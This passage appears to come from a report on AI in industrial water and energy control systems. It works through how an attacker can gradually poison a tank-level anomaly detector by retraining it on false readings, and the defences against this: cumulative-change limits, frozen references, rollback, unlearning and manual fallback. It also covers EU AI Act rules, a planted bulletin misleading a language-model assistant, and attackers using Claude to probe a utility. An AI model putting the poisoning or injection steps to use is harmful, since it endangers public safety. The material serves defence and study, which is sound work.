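| 7. Release | The plant's computer installs the file only if its hash matches that of the approved candidate | A file that someone swapped or damaged after the tests |
| 8. Rollback | The waterworks keeps the old version and all earlier ones | Faults that appear only later |

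Measuring with the rod is the main defence against gradual poisoning. In the attack on the chlorine tank, the first false reading is 520 millimetres when the true depth is 500. A rod measurement accurate to 10 millimetres reveals the difference within a week, before any false reading has left quarantine. If the attacker imitates a worn sensor by adding 6 millimetres a month, the error reaches 12 millimetres in the second month, which the rod also reveals. Some quantities are harder to check. For the pressure in a buried pipe, staff might need a portable gauge or a second sensor from another supplier.

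The procedure also slows adaptation. With 30 days of quarantine and two weeks of parallel running, the newest reading used to train any installed version is at least 44 days old.

### A limit on cumulative change

Suppose the waterworks adds a rule that the learned mean may move at most 50 millimetres from its commissioning value of 500 without a person's approval. If *c*₀ is the commissioning value, *L* the limit and *r* the distance from the mean that the detector accepts, the highest reading that can pass is

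*c*₀ + *L* + *r* = 500 + 50 + 20 = 570 millimetres

At full speed, the attacker moves the mean to 548 in eight updates. The ninth update would move it to 554, but it has to wait for approval. The attack therefore fails, because it needs the detector to accept 800.

A limit on each update would not have the same effect, because the attack moves the mean by only 6 millimetres at a time. It would pass any limit of 6 millimetres or more, however far the mean had already moved.

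The approver can still make a mistake. If each approval resets the reference to the current mean, the attacker gains another 50 millimetres every time and needs five mistaken approvals to get 800 accepted. The approver should ask for a fresh hand measurement before agreeing. The limit also does not stop an attacker who reports 500 while the tank runs empty, because that reading was acceptable from the start.

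Genuine changes beyond the limit must also wait for approval. Suppose the town grows and staff raise the usual depth by 5 millimetres a month. The thirteenth update would move the mean past 550. If nobody approves it, genuine readings start to raise alarms the following month.

### Testing on a frozen reference

A frozen reference is a trusted dataset or earlier model that nobody updates. At the waterworks, it could be a year of readings that staff checked against hand measurements, and the first detector trained on them.

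Testing each candidate model on the frozen readings would stop the attack on the chlorine tank earlier than the 50-millimetre limit does. From the fourth update onward, the candidate rejects the normal reading of 500 and fails the test.

A neural network is more flexible than this simple detector and can learn to accept both the old normal readings and the planned attack. Kravchik and colleagues counted their attacks as successful only if the detector accepted both. Such a detector would pass any similar test on normal readings, so the waterworks also needs to test it on recordings of attacks.

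A plant that has never been attacked can test a candidate detector on recordings of simulated attacks. The simulated attacks should vary in size, speed and location, because a poisoned detector may miss only one kind. The plant should not use the recordings for training or for setting the threshold, because a good test result would then be weak evidence that the detector catches new attacks. Even a candidate that catches all of 20 recorded attacks could have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence, assuming that future attacks resemble the recorded ones.

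An outdated reference raises false alarms. If growth of 5 millimetres a month is real, the candidate rejects the old depth of 500 from the seventh update onward and fails the test, even though it has learned correctly. The frozen detector also flags the new depths as abnormal. Staff then have to build a new reference from newly verified readings. They should check it more carefully than an ordinary update, because any false reading in it will distort all later comparisons.

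### What parallel running reveals

During two weeks of parallel running, the old version and the candidate both receive 20,160 readings. If the old version flags 1% of them and the candidate flags 3%, the candidate raises about 400 more alarms. Staff would notice the extra alarms before any of them reached the operator.

Parallel running provides little evidence about missed attacks. If a plant suffers one attack a year, a two-week trial has about a 4% chance of including it. Parallel running also does not catch gradual poisoning, because the attacker chooses readings that the old version accepts, and the candidate, trained on similar readings, usually accepts them too.

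CISA recommends that operators test an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems, including real hardware, before trying it in production. Simulated controllers can speed up the tests when physical effects do not matter. If a candidate model fails because the data historian has switched from metres to millimetres, it should fail in these tests, well before the two-week trial.

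### Fixed models, scheduled retraining and continuous learning

The waterworks could avoid poisoning through retraining altogether by never retraining. The table compares three schedules for the chlorine tank, without any of the other controls:

| | Never retrained | Retrained monthly | Retrained nightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real depth rises by 6 mm a month | False alarms from the fourth month | Detector lags by up to 20 mm | Detector lags by less than 1 mm |
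| Time an attacker needs to get 800 mm accepted | Impossible through retraining | 47 months | 47 days |
| Approvals a year, if a person checks every update | 0 | 12 | 365 |

A fixed detector remains exposed to false records in its original training data. It can also become less secure as the plant changes, because staff who tire of false alarms may widen the range it accepts.

Monthly retraining seems reasonable for a tank whose normal depth changes over months. Nightly retraining makes more sense for a demand forecast, because it has to follow sudden changes in habits and staff can check it against real consumption the next day. Someone approving 365 updates a year will probably stop looking closely, so continuous learning needs automatic limits.

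Mixing old data into each update slows an attacker. Kravchik and colleagues normally retrained on the false readings and the latest part of the original data. When they instead retrained on a fixed number of random samples from the old and new data, the attacker needed more false sequences, but the overall findings stayed the same.

### Measured evidence for the controls

In 2021 experiments, Kravchik and colleagues tested three ways to make poisoning harder. Lowering the alarm threshold increased the number of false sequences the attacker needed, and below a certain level the attack stopped working. Setting the threshold too low, however, causes more false alarms.

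As the SWaT results showed, detectors that process longer sequences also usually resisted poisoning better, but they were slightly worse at detecting attacks. Across all the attacks in the dataset, the average F1 score was 0.846 for single records and between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40, a loss of 2% to 3%.

They also ran two detectors side by side, one for short and one for long sequences, with either able to raise the alarm. The attacker then had to mislead both at once. The table shows how many false sequences this took on artificial waves:

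| Detector | Attack of size 0.4 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 records at a time | 5 | 8 |
| 22 records at a time | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

The pair of detectors slowed the attack but did not stop it. Still, 62 sequences amount to more than six times the original training data, and at one sequence per monthly update the attack would take over five years. The evidence is thin because the researchers tested only one pair of detectors against one attack method and did not repeat the test on plant data. They also do not report a separate detection score for the pair, which could raise more false alarms than either detector alone.

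The autoencoder's limited output range acted much like a limit on cumulative change. On the artificial waves, it capped attacks that pushed the signal above its peak at a size of 0.5, however long the attacker kept trying. Attacks that stayed within the wave's normal range reached 0.9. Like the 50-millimetre limit, the cap cannot stop false readings that fall within the normal range.

Kravchik and colleagues did not test quarantine, frozen references, parallel running, human approval or rollback. Support for these controls comes mainly from official guidance and engineering practice. With the signed data revisions that NSA recommends, an approver could see who changed the training data. CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, so that investigators can trace its decisions, and repeatedly testing models in simulated environments before deployment. CISA does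 not report how much these measures reduce successful attacks.

CISA also gives an example of monitoring between updates, in which a program tracks the downtime that a maintenance model predicts and flags outliers. If the model normally predicts about 4 hours for a pump repair, with a standard deviation of half an hour, a common three-standard-deviation rule would flag predictions outside 2.5 to 5.5 hours. This catches sudden failures, but it catches slow changes only if the limits stay tied to an old baseline.

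### Finding the last clean version

When staff discover that a model has learned from false data, they need to decide which earlier version to restore. The last version that still detects the attack is usually the wrong choice, because the false data has distorted it too. For the chlorine tank, the version after the 46th update still raises an alarm at 800 millimetres, but its mean is already 276 millimetres too high, and one more update would complete the attack.

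The waterworks needs a version of the model trained only on readings from before the attack began. If hand measurements with the rod matched the sensor on 3 March but not on 10 March, staff should go back to a version whose training data ends on 3 March or earlier. Without hand measurements, they would have to search repair records, network logs and the history of the stored data for the first sign of tampering.

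The waterworks must also keep enough earlier versions of the detector. If it kept only the previous three, their means would be 764, 770 and 776 millimetres, and none would be useful. A small detector takes up little space, so the waterworks can easily keep every version.

CISA advises operators to define a known good state, so that they can tell when to restore a system from backup. If staff restore the old detector without repairing the sensor, the attack can start again. The old version may also be out of date and raise false alarms until staff retrain it on verified readings. Meanwhile, the plant can fall back on conventional alarms and manual checks.

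### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular records from a trained model. Ideally, the result is the model that training would have produced without those records.

This is easy for a detector that stores a plain average. Suppose 1,000 readings have a mean of 500.2 millimetres, and ten of them were forged at 520. Removing these gives

(1,000 × 500.2 − 10 × 520)/990 = 500

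Removing false records from a k-nearest neighbours (KNN) model is simple, because staff can delete them from its file and reset the threshold. In a neural network, each record influences many parameters and every later training step builds on the result, so a record's effect can't simply be subtracted. The only sure method is to retrain the network without the bad records. Splitting the data among separately trained models that vote on the result reduces the work. If a waterworks trains one model on each month of a year's data, false readings from March require retraining only one of the twelve.

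Approximate methods change the trained network directly, for example by continuing training so that the model's error rises on the bad records and stays low on good ones. This can be much faster than retraining from scratch but, as with removing a backdoor, it is hard to prove that the bad records no longer influence the model.

Recovering from poisoned data is harder when each version of a detector filters the readings used to train the next. Suppose false readings enter the training data in March, and the poisoned detector rejects genuine readings in April. Deleting the false readings does not restore the genuine ones. Staff have to return to the last clean version and repeat every later update, so the data historian must also keep the readings that raised alarms.

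No form of unlearning identifies bad data, so a false reading that staff overlook continues to influence the model. Unlearning matters less for small plant detectors, which are easy to retrain, than for large language models, where a utility depends on the supplier to do it.

### When EU law treats infrastructure AI as high-risk

Apart from its bans, the European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for AI systems on those it classifies as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the high-risk list in Annex III includes safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system used by a waterworks is therefore not automatically high-risk.

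The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety aspects of automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

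Recital 55 of the original Act, part of its introduction, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take the same line. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft requires a system to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, and leaves out functions that merely inform or optimise. At the waterworks, the rules would probably work like this:

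| AI system | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Demand forecast for buying electricity cheaply | Not high-risk, because it only optimises costs |
| Detector that looks only for intruders in the computer network | Not high-risk, because it serves only cybersecurity |
| Model that stops chlorine dosing before the water becomes harmful | High-risk, because it protects people's health |
| Detector that warns staff of leaks and forged readings | Unclear |

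The last case is unclear. The detector has a purpose beyond cybersecurity, and recital 55 lists water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component, but a detector that only sends warnings might count as merely informative under the draft. The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The drafts appeared in May, before the new definition became law.

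Researchers have demonstrated gradual poisoning on cyberattack detectors, but the exclusion may leave these detectors outside the Act's rules on data poisoning unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

### Article 15 and monitoring after sale

Article 15 sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendment did not change its wording. If a system keeps learning in service, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and address any such feedback loops. This risk arises, for example, when a maintenance model learns from pumps repaired on its advice.

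The article also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data and pre-trained components. It doesn't prescribe a particular method, so a supplier could use frozen references and limits on cumulative change, but would have to show that they suit the system.

Under the amendment, a product that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This does not appear to cover the rule on feedback loops, because that rule is a robustness requirement.

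These duties fall mainly on the provider, which is usually the company that sells the system. A waterworks becomes the provider if it builds its own high-risk detector or substantially modifies a system it has bought. After such a modification, the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to supply documentation, explain known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

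Retraining does not always count as a substantial modification. Article 43 exempts changes to a learning system if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the initial assessment. A supplier might declare the 50-millimetre limit at that assessment. Updates within the limit would then need no new assessment, but a larger change might.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after the sale and throughout the system's life. The European Union dropped plans for a binding template for the monitoring plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

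### The postponement to December 2027

The main duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. AI that is high-risk because EU product-safety law covers it has until 2 August 2028. The European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and national authorities were not yet in place.

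Systems already on the market before the December date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, so a waterworks could buy one in 2029 without the duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some municipal utilities, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Neither the amended article on older systems nor the recital that explains it mentions retraining, so it is uncertain whether monthly updates could add up to a significant design change.

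## From a wrong model output to physical damage

A wrong model output causes physical damage only if it prompts a harmful action or hides a fault, and the plant's other safeguards also fail. A model that only gives advice leaves more of these safeguards in place than one that changes settings by itself.

### A stuck level reading

At ten o'clock the waterworks' storage tank stands at 3.00 metres. The pump has been off since 08:20, and the town is drawing 1 centimetre a minute. An intruder now freezes the sensor's reading at 3.00. The PLC starts the pump only when the reading falls to 2 metres, so the pump stays off, and the tank will be empty at 15:00. The table shows when each barrier could prevent this if all the earlier ones have failed:

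| Time | True level | Barrier | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:06 | 2.94 m | A detector that forecasts an hour ahead raises an alarm, because the reading is 6 cm above its forecast | Its training data contained stuck readings marked as normal |
| From about 10:15 | 2.85 m | The operator notices a flat line on the screen | The operator looks only when there is an alarm |
| 12:20 | 1.60 m | A timer in the PLC starts the pump after four hours of rest | The intruder has changed the PLC's program |
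| 12:30 | 1.50 m | An independent sensor, a float switch, sounds an alarm | The alarm passes through the same PLC |
| 13:20 | 1.00 m | A separate safety system, a second float wired to the pump's starter, switches the pump on | The float has jammed, and nobody has tested it for years |
| Before 15:00 | Above 0 m | Staff start the pump by hand | Nobody is on site, or nobody there knows how |

If a second timer stops the pump after two hours, the PLC can keep the water level between 1.60 and 4.00 metres at normal demand without a sensor reading. In a heatwave, when the town draws 1.5 centimetres a minute, the tank would run dry during the pump's second rest. The timers therefore give staff time to find the fault but cannot replace the sensor.

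Barriers protect a plant best when they fail independently. If the detector, the operator, the timer and the float alarm each fail independently in one attack out of 10, all four fail together in one attack out of 10,000. But if the operator checks the screen only when the detector raises an alarm, the operator misses every attack the detector misses, and all four barriers fail in one attack out of 1,000. If the float alarm also fails whenever the PLC's timer does, all four fail in one attack out of 100.

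A safety system needs the same independence. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant put malware, later named Triton, into the safety controllers. The float and starter at the waterworks contain no software, so malware cannot infect them. Many organisations may not have looked for such shared failures. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) describes a SANS survey of 330 professionals in which only 23% said that their recovery planning included OT cyber risks in engineering safety assessments.

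### Models that advise, detect or control

An advisory model might forecast low demand and recommend filling the tank to only 3 metres tonight. An operator who knows about tomorrow's fair can ignore the advice. CISA suggests putting recommendations from such passive systems through the plant's existing approval process for changes. Human review probably becomes less careful as the model proves reliable, because an operator who has seen 300 good recommendations may barely read the next one.

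A detector that fails to raise an alarm matters only when there is also a leak, a broken sensor or an attack. Nobody is then prompted to investigate, so the operator has no chance to overrule the model, as they could if it gave bad advice.

A model that changes control settings can cause damage without a person acting on its output. For example, a model might set the level at which the PLC stops the pump, to make use of cheap electricity at night. If it sets that level to 5.00 metres and the tank is 4.50 metres high, the tank overflows 25 minutes after passing its usual limit of 4.00 metres. CISA warns that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice them, and recommends limiting how much AI can control OT without human involvement.

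Some plants already give AI this kind of access. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports another SANS survey, in which 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure whether another 26% could. One reason is that the AI company, the cloud host and the equipment vendor each supply a part, and none documents what the parts can do together. In the survey that Nozomi Networks co-sponsored, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity.

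Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends four checks between the AI and the controller:

- Reject values outside the equipment's limits.
- Cap how fast a value can change.
- Flag anything outside the normal operating range.
- Require a person to approve changes that affect safety.

The first check would reject a stop level of 5.00 metres but not one of 2.10, which is well within the tank's range. But with a start level of 2.00, the pump would then start every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day instead of about five, and the motor could burn out. The other checks would slow the change and alert staff. If the setting can move by only 10 centimetres an hour, going from 4.00 to 2.10 takes 19 hours, and a warning for any stop level below 3.00 would reach staff after about ten.

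### How the three risks combine

An attacker who wants to hide the stuck reading must first make the detector accept it. Cloud exposure, drift and retraining can each help the attacker do this.

An attacker who copied the readings and the model from the cloud provider would see what the detector has learned and where its threshold lies. Old alarm files would also help, because they show which readings the detector flagged. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) summarises a report by the OT security company Dragos, which found that several state-aligned groups began mapping control loops in 2025. The groups identified engineering computers and took configuration and alarm files to learn how the processes behave.

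As the pumps wear, their readings drift and set off false alarms, so staff at the waterworks decide to retrain the detector every month on recent readings.

Retraining then lets the attacker change the detector. While the pump is off, the level falls by 1 centimetre a minute, so a reading can freeze for five minutes before its error exceeds the 5-centimetre threshold. The attacker uses control of the sensor to insert many five-minute freezes. If the next version of the detector tolerates slightly longer ones, the attacker extends them. A weekly hand measurement would probably miss freezes this short. A second sensor with its own cable and continuous records would show a different level during each freeze.

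The evidence covers separate stages of this sequence. Dragos documented attackers collecting files but not using them for poisoning. In most tests of gradual poisoning, the attacker was assumed to know the detector already, so the tests did not measure how hard that knowledge is to obtain. An attacker would have to succeed at every stage in the same plant while keeping control of the sensor for months.

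### Switching back to conventional automation

CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when a model's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. Operators should also add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to their safety and incident procedures. For the model that sets the stop level, the waterworks could program the PLC to return to its fixed limits of 2 and 4 metres if

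- no new setting arrives for 15 minutes
- the model requests a level outside 3.00 to 4.00 metres
- its forecast of daily demand is wrong by more than 20% on three successive days.

The waterworks then pays more for electricity but still has water. A person should decide when to switch the model back on, because an unstable model could otherwise switch on and off repeatedly.

Performance thresholds work less well for a detector, because a poisoned one may raise fewer alarms than before and therefore look better. The waterworks can test it with a simulated fault every month and switch to simpler alarms if it misses one. A fixed rule that reports any level unchanged for ten minutes would catch the stuck sensor without machine learning, although an attacker could avoid it by making the false reading fluctuate. CISA also recommends checking whether an established technology would meet the need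 before buying an AI system.

The agencies are stricter about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. One of their reasons is that these models can make up plausible but false information. A planted service bulletin might also cause an assistant to give the maximum pressure of pump 2 as 9 bar instead of 6. An operator who acts on that answer formally makes the decision, but bases it on a false figure, so human approval alone does not solve the problem. A mechanical relief valve set at 6 bar would still open at that pressure, because it does not depend on the assistant's answer.

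### How long plants can run by hand

When an AI system stops working, conventional automation usually keeps running. A serious cyberattack may disable that automation too, and staff then have to operate the equipment by hand.

The SANS Institute asked about this more severe case in its 2026 survey of industrial security, which it presented in November in a sponsored webcast, *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), only 15% of the 696 practitioners surveyed said their critical processes could sustain safe production for more than 48 hours in manual mode without central control. Another 34% said theirs were partially capable, and 40% did not know. Even if all those who did not know turned out to be fully capable, the total would be only 55%.

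The 85% figure comes from a question about losing the central control system, so it does not show how many plants would stop if their AI failed. It also does not show that manual capability has collapsed. In 2023 the SANS Institute found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident, but having such a plan is easier than maintaining safe production for two days.

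Security leaders were much more confident than practitioners. All the leaders who answered expected their plants to keep running if an attacker compromised the entire office network. Of these, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated OT and 62% temporarily by hand. SANS cautions that the sample of leaders was smaller, and the leaders answered a question about the office network rather than the central control system. Only 58% of the leaders' OT exercises require plant managers and frontline staff, who would have to do the manual work, to take part.

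To run the waterworks by hand, staff have to read a gauge and switch the pump on or off about ten times a day, including at night. Two people could manage that for a weekend. A regional utility with 40 such tanks would have to switch pumps nearly 400 times a day, at sites that may be an hour's drive apart.

Staff also need to keep their manual skills. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may lose them, and suggests training staff to check AI output with other sensors or their own senses. The guidance gives no measurements of this loss, and existing evidence concerns retirement and staff turnover instead. In the 2026 SANS survey, 68% said that losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response or create a severe risk. Shankar Somasundaram, who heads the device-inventory company Asimily, told Help Net Security about plants that had a backup of a controller but no longer employed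 the engineer who knew why it was configured that way (*The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring faster*, 2026).

AI may hide this shortage for a while. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that 33% of surveyed organisations were deploying AI or automation to make up for missing staff. If the AI then fails, the plant has neither the system nor the people it replaced. SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant manually.

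### When a provider fails

A cloud service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. The waterworks can do without its leak detector for that long. An outage is riskier for a model that controls the pump, because the PLC might keep the last setting it received. If that setting was 3.00 metres and a heatwave begins, the town has a metre less water in reserve than usual. Programming the PLC to return to 4.00 metres after 15 minutes without contact avoids this.

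A provider can also disappear for good. Robert M. Lee, the head of Dragos, expects a correction in the AI market. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, Lee (2026) advises companies to ask what would happen if an AI application or its data became unavailable overnight, and to keep the ability to work manually or with older systems. In a SANS survey about conventional suppliers, 10% of respondents said they could operate indefinitely if their main automation vendor disappeared, while 58% said they would become unable to operate within a year. The survey did not cover AI vendors, which may be easier to replace as long as plants use AI mainly for advice.

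In 2025 a software system supplied by Collins Aerospace failed, causing weeks of flight cancellations and delays. The failure did not involve an AI model. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) cites the failure as a reason to have rapid recovery or manual fallbacks for critical systems that third parties run.

### Attacks on real infrastructure

In late 2025 attackers struck wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. ITPro's *CISA shares lessons learned from Polish power grid hack* reports that the targeted systems all used default usernames and passwords and did not require a second proof of identity at login. The attackers, who ITPro says were probably backed by the Russian government, could therefore log in and take over control devices without having to mislead a model. A security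 executive quoted in the article says they damaged equipment. Lee calls this the first major coordinated cyberattack on distributed energy sources.

The same was broadly true of attacks on US water systems this year. By early August, intruders had hit systems in at least seven states through PLCs reachable from the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026). Operators lost monitoring or control, and some attacks impaired water operations.

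Attackers used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI in an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes how they used the models to write scripts and look for routes from the office network into OT. Claude, Anthropic's model, identified an industrial gateway as a promising target. The attempt to enter OT failed. Dragos, which analysed the case, found faster use of known techniques against control systems but no new ones.

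None of these accounts mentions a poisoned model, and the joint guidance from CISA and its partners describes no confirmed case at a working plant. In the announcement from Nozomi Networks, Tom Sego, head of the security company BlastWave, says attackers already use AI to poison the models that automate networks. He gives no example, and BlastWave sells protection against such attackers.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that poisoning never happens. The effects of gradual poisoning can look like those of a worn sensor, and few plants would examine old training data after a breakdown. If investigators recognised and published one case in ten, there would still be a 35% chance that the public had heard of none after ten cases, and about a 5% chance after 28. The lack of reports is therefore evidence against frequent poisoning, but does little to rule out a few isolated cases.

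The public record is also incomplete for ordinary attacks. Waterfall counted 57 publicly recorded attacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, and TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* describes such attacks as still rare. Yet 34% of the 696 people in the 2026 SANS survey reported an OT incident in the previous year, and 72% of those incidents caused downtime. If each affected respondent had one incident, about 170 incidents caused downtime. The two figures cover different periods and SANS uses a broader definition, but the gap suggests that many incidents never become public.

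### How much AI adds to existing risk

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues in Food Engineering that a company following the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". The standards require companies to divide their plants into zones with only approved connections between them, so AI software in a controller cannot contact the internet unless someone has allowed it. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation says in the same article that AI does not fundamentally change how companies should manage cybersecurity. The attacks in Poland and on US waterworks support this view, because better passwords and fewer internet connections would have stopped them or made them much harder.

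The opposing argument is that learned models can fail without anyone breaking a security rule. CISA lists drift, false alarms and decisions that nobody can explain among the risks of AI in OT. It notes that current AI standards mostly suit office IT, and leaves open whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for OT. Lee adds that autonomous decisions make it harder to find the cause of an accident in plants that already record too little.

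People on both sides have something to sell or defend. Reynolds led the organisation behind the standards he recommends, and Rockwell makes industrial control equipment. Lee's company, Dragos, sells monitoring for OT, and he supports his case with a figure from its own report, in which organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 across the industry. Companies that can afford such monitoring may also do many other things better, which could explain some of the gap. CISA has no product to sell, although several security vendors contributed to its guidance.

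The waterworks example suggests that each side is right about different failures:

| Problem | Established measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits the historian | Separate networks, access controls and logs | Misuse by someone with valid access |
| An intruder at the AI provider tries to enter the plant | A block on incoming connections | Theft of data already sent |
| A sensor reports false levels | Calibration and a second sensor | Small or brief errors that enter the training data |
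| Staff label an attack as normal operation | None in network security | A detector that accepts similar attacks |
| A worn pump makes forecasts inaccurate | Maintenance of the pump | A model that stays wrong until the repair or an update |
| A model requests an unsafe setting | Limits in the PLC and a separate safety system | Harmful settings within the limits |

Zone rules control which devices may communicate but don't check whether their readings are true. They would let a stuck tank-level reading through because the sensor is supposed to send tank levels. Traditional engineering covers part of this gap, since a float switch starts the pump whether the fault comes from poisoning, drift or a broken cable.

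*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by an industry group called the OT Cyber Coalition, recommends that the US government strengthen both basic security and the ability to operate during disruptions. If a small utility with a limited budget still has the factory password on its PLC, it should change that password before testing the detector for poisoning, because an intruder who can operate the pump directly has little need to deceive the model.
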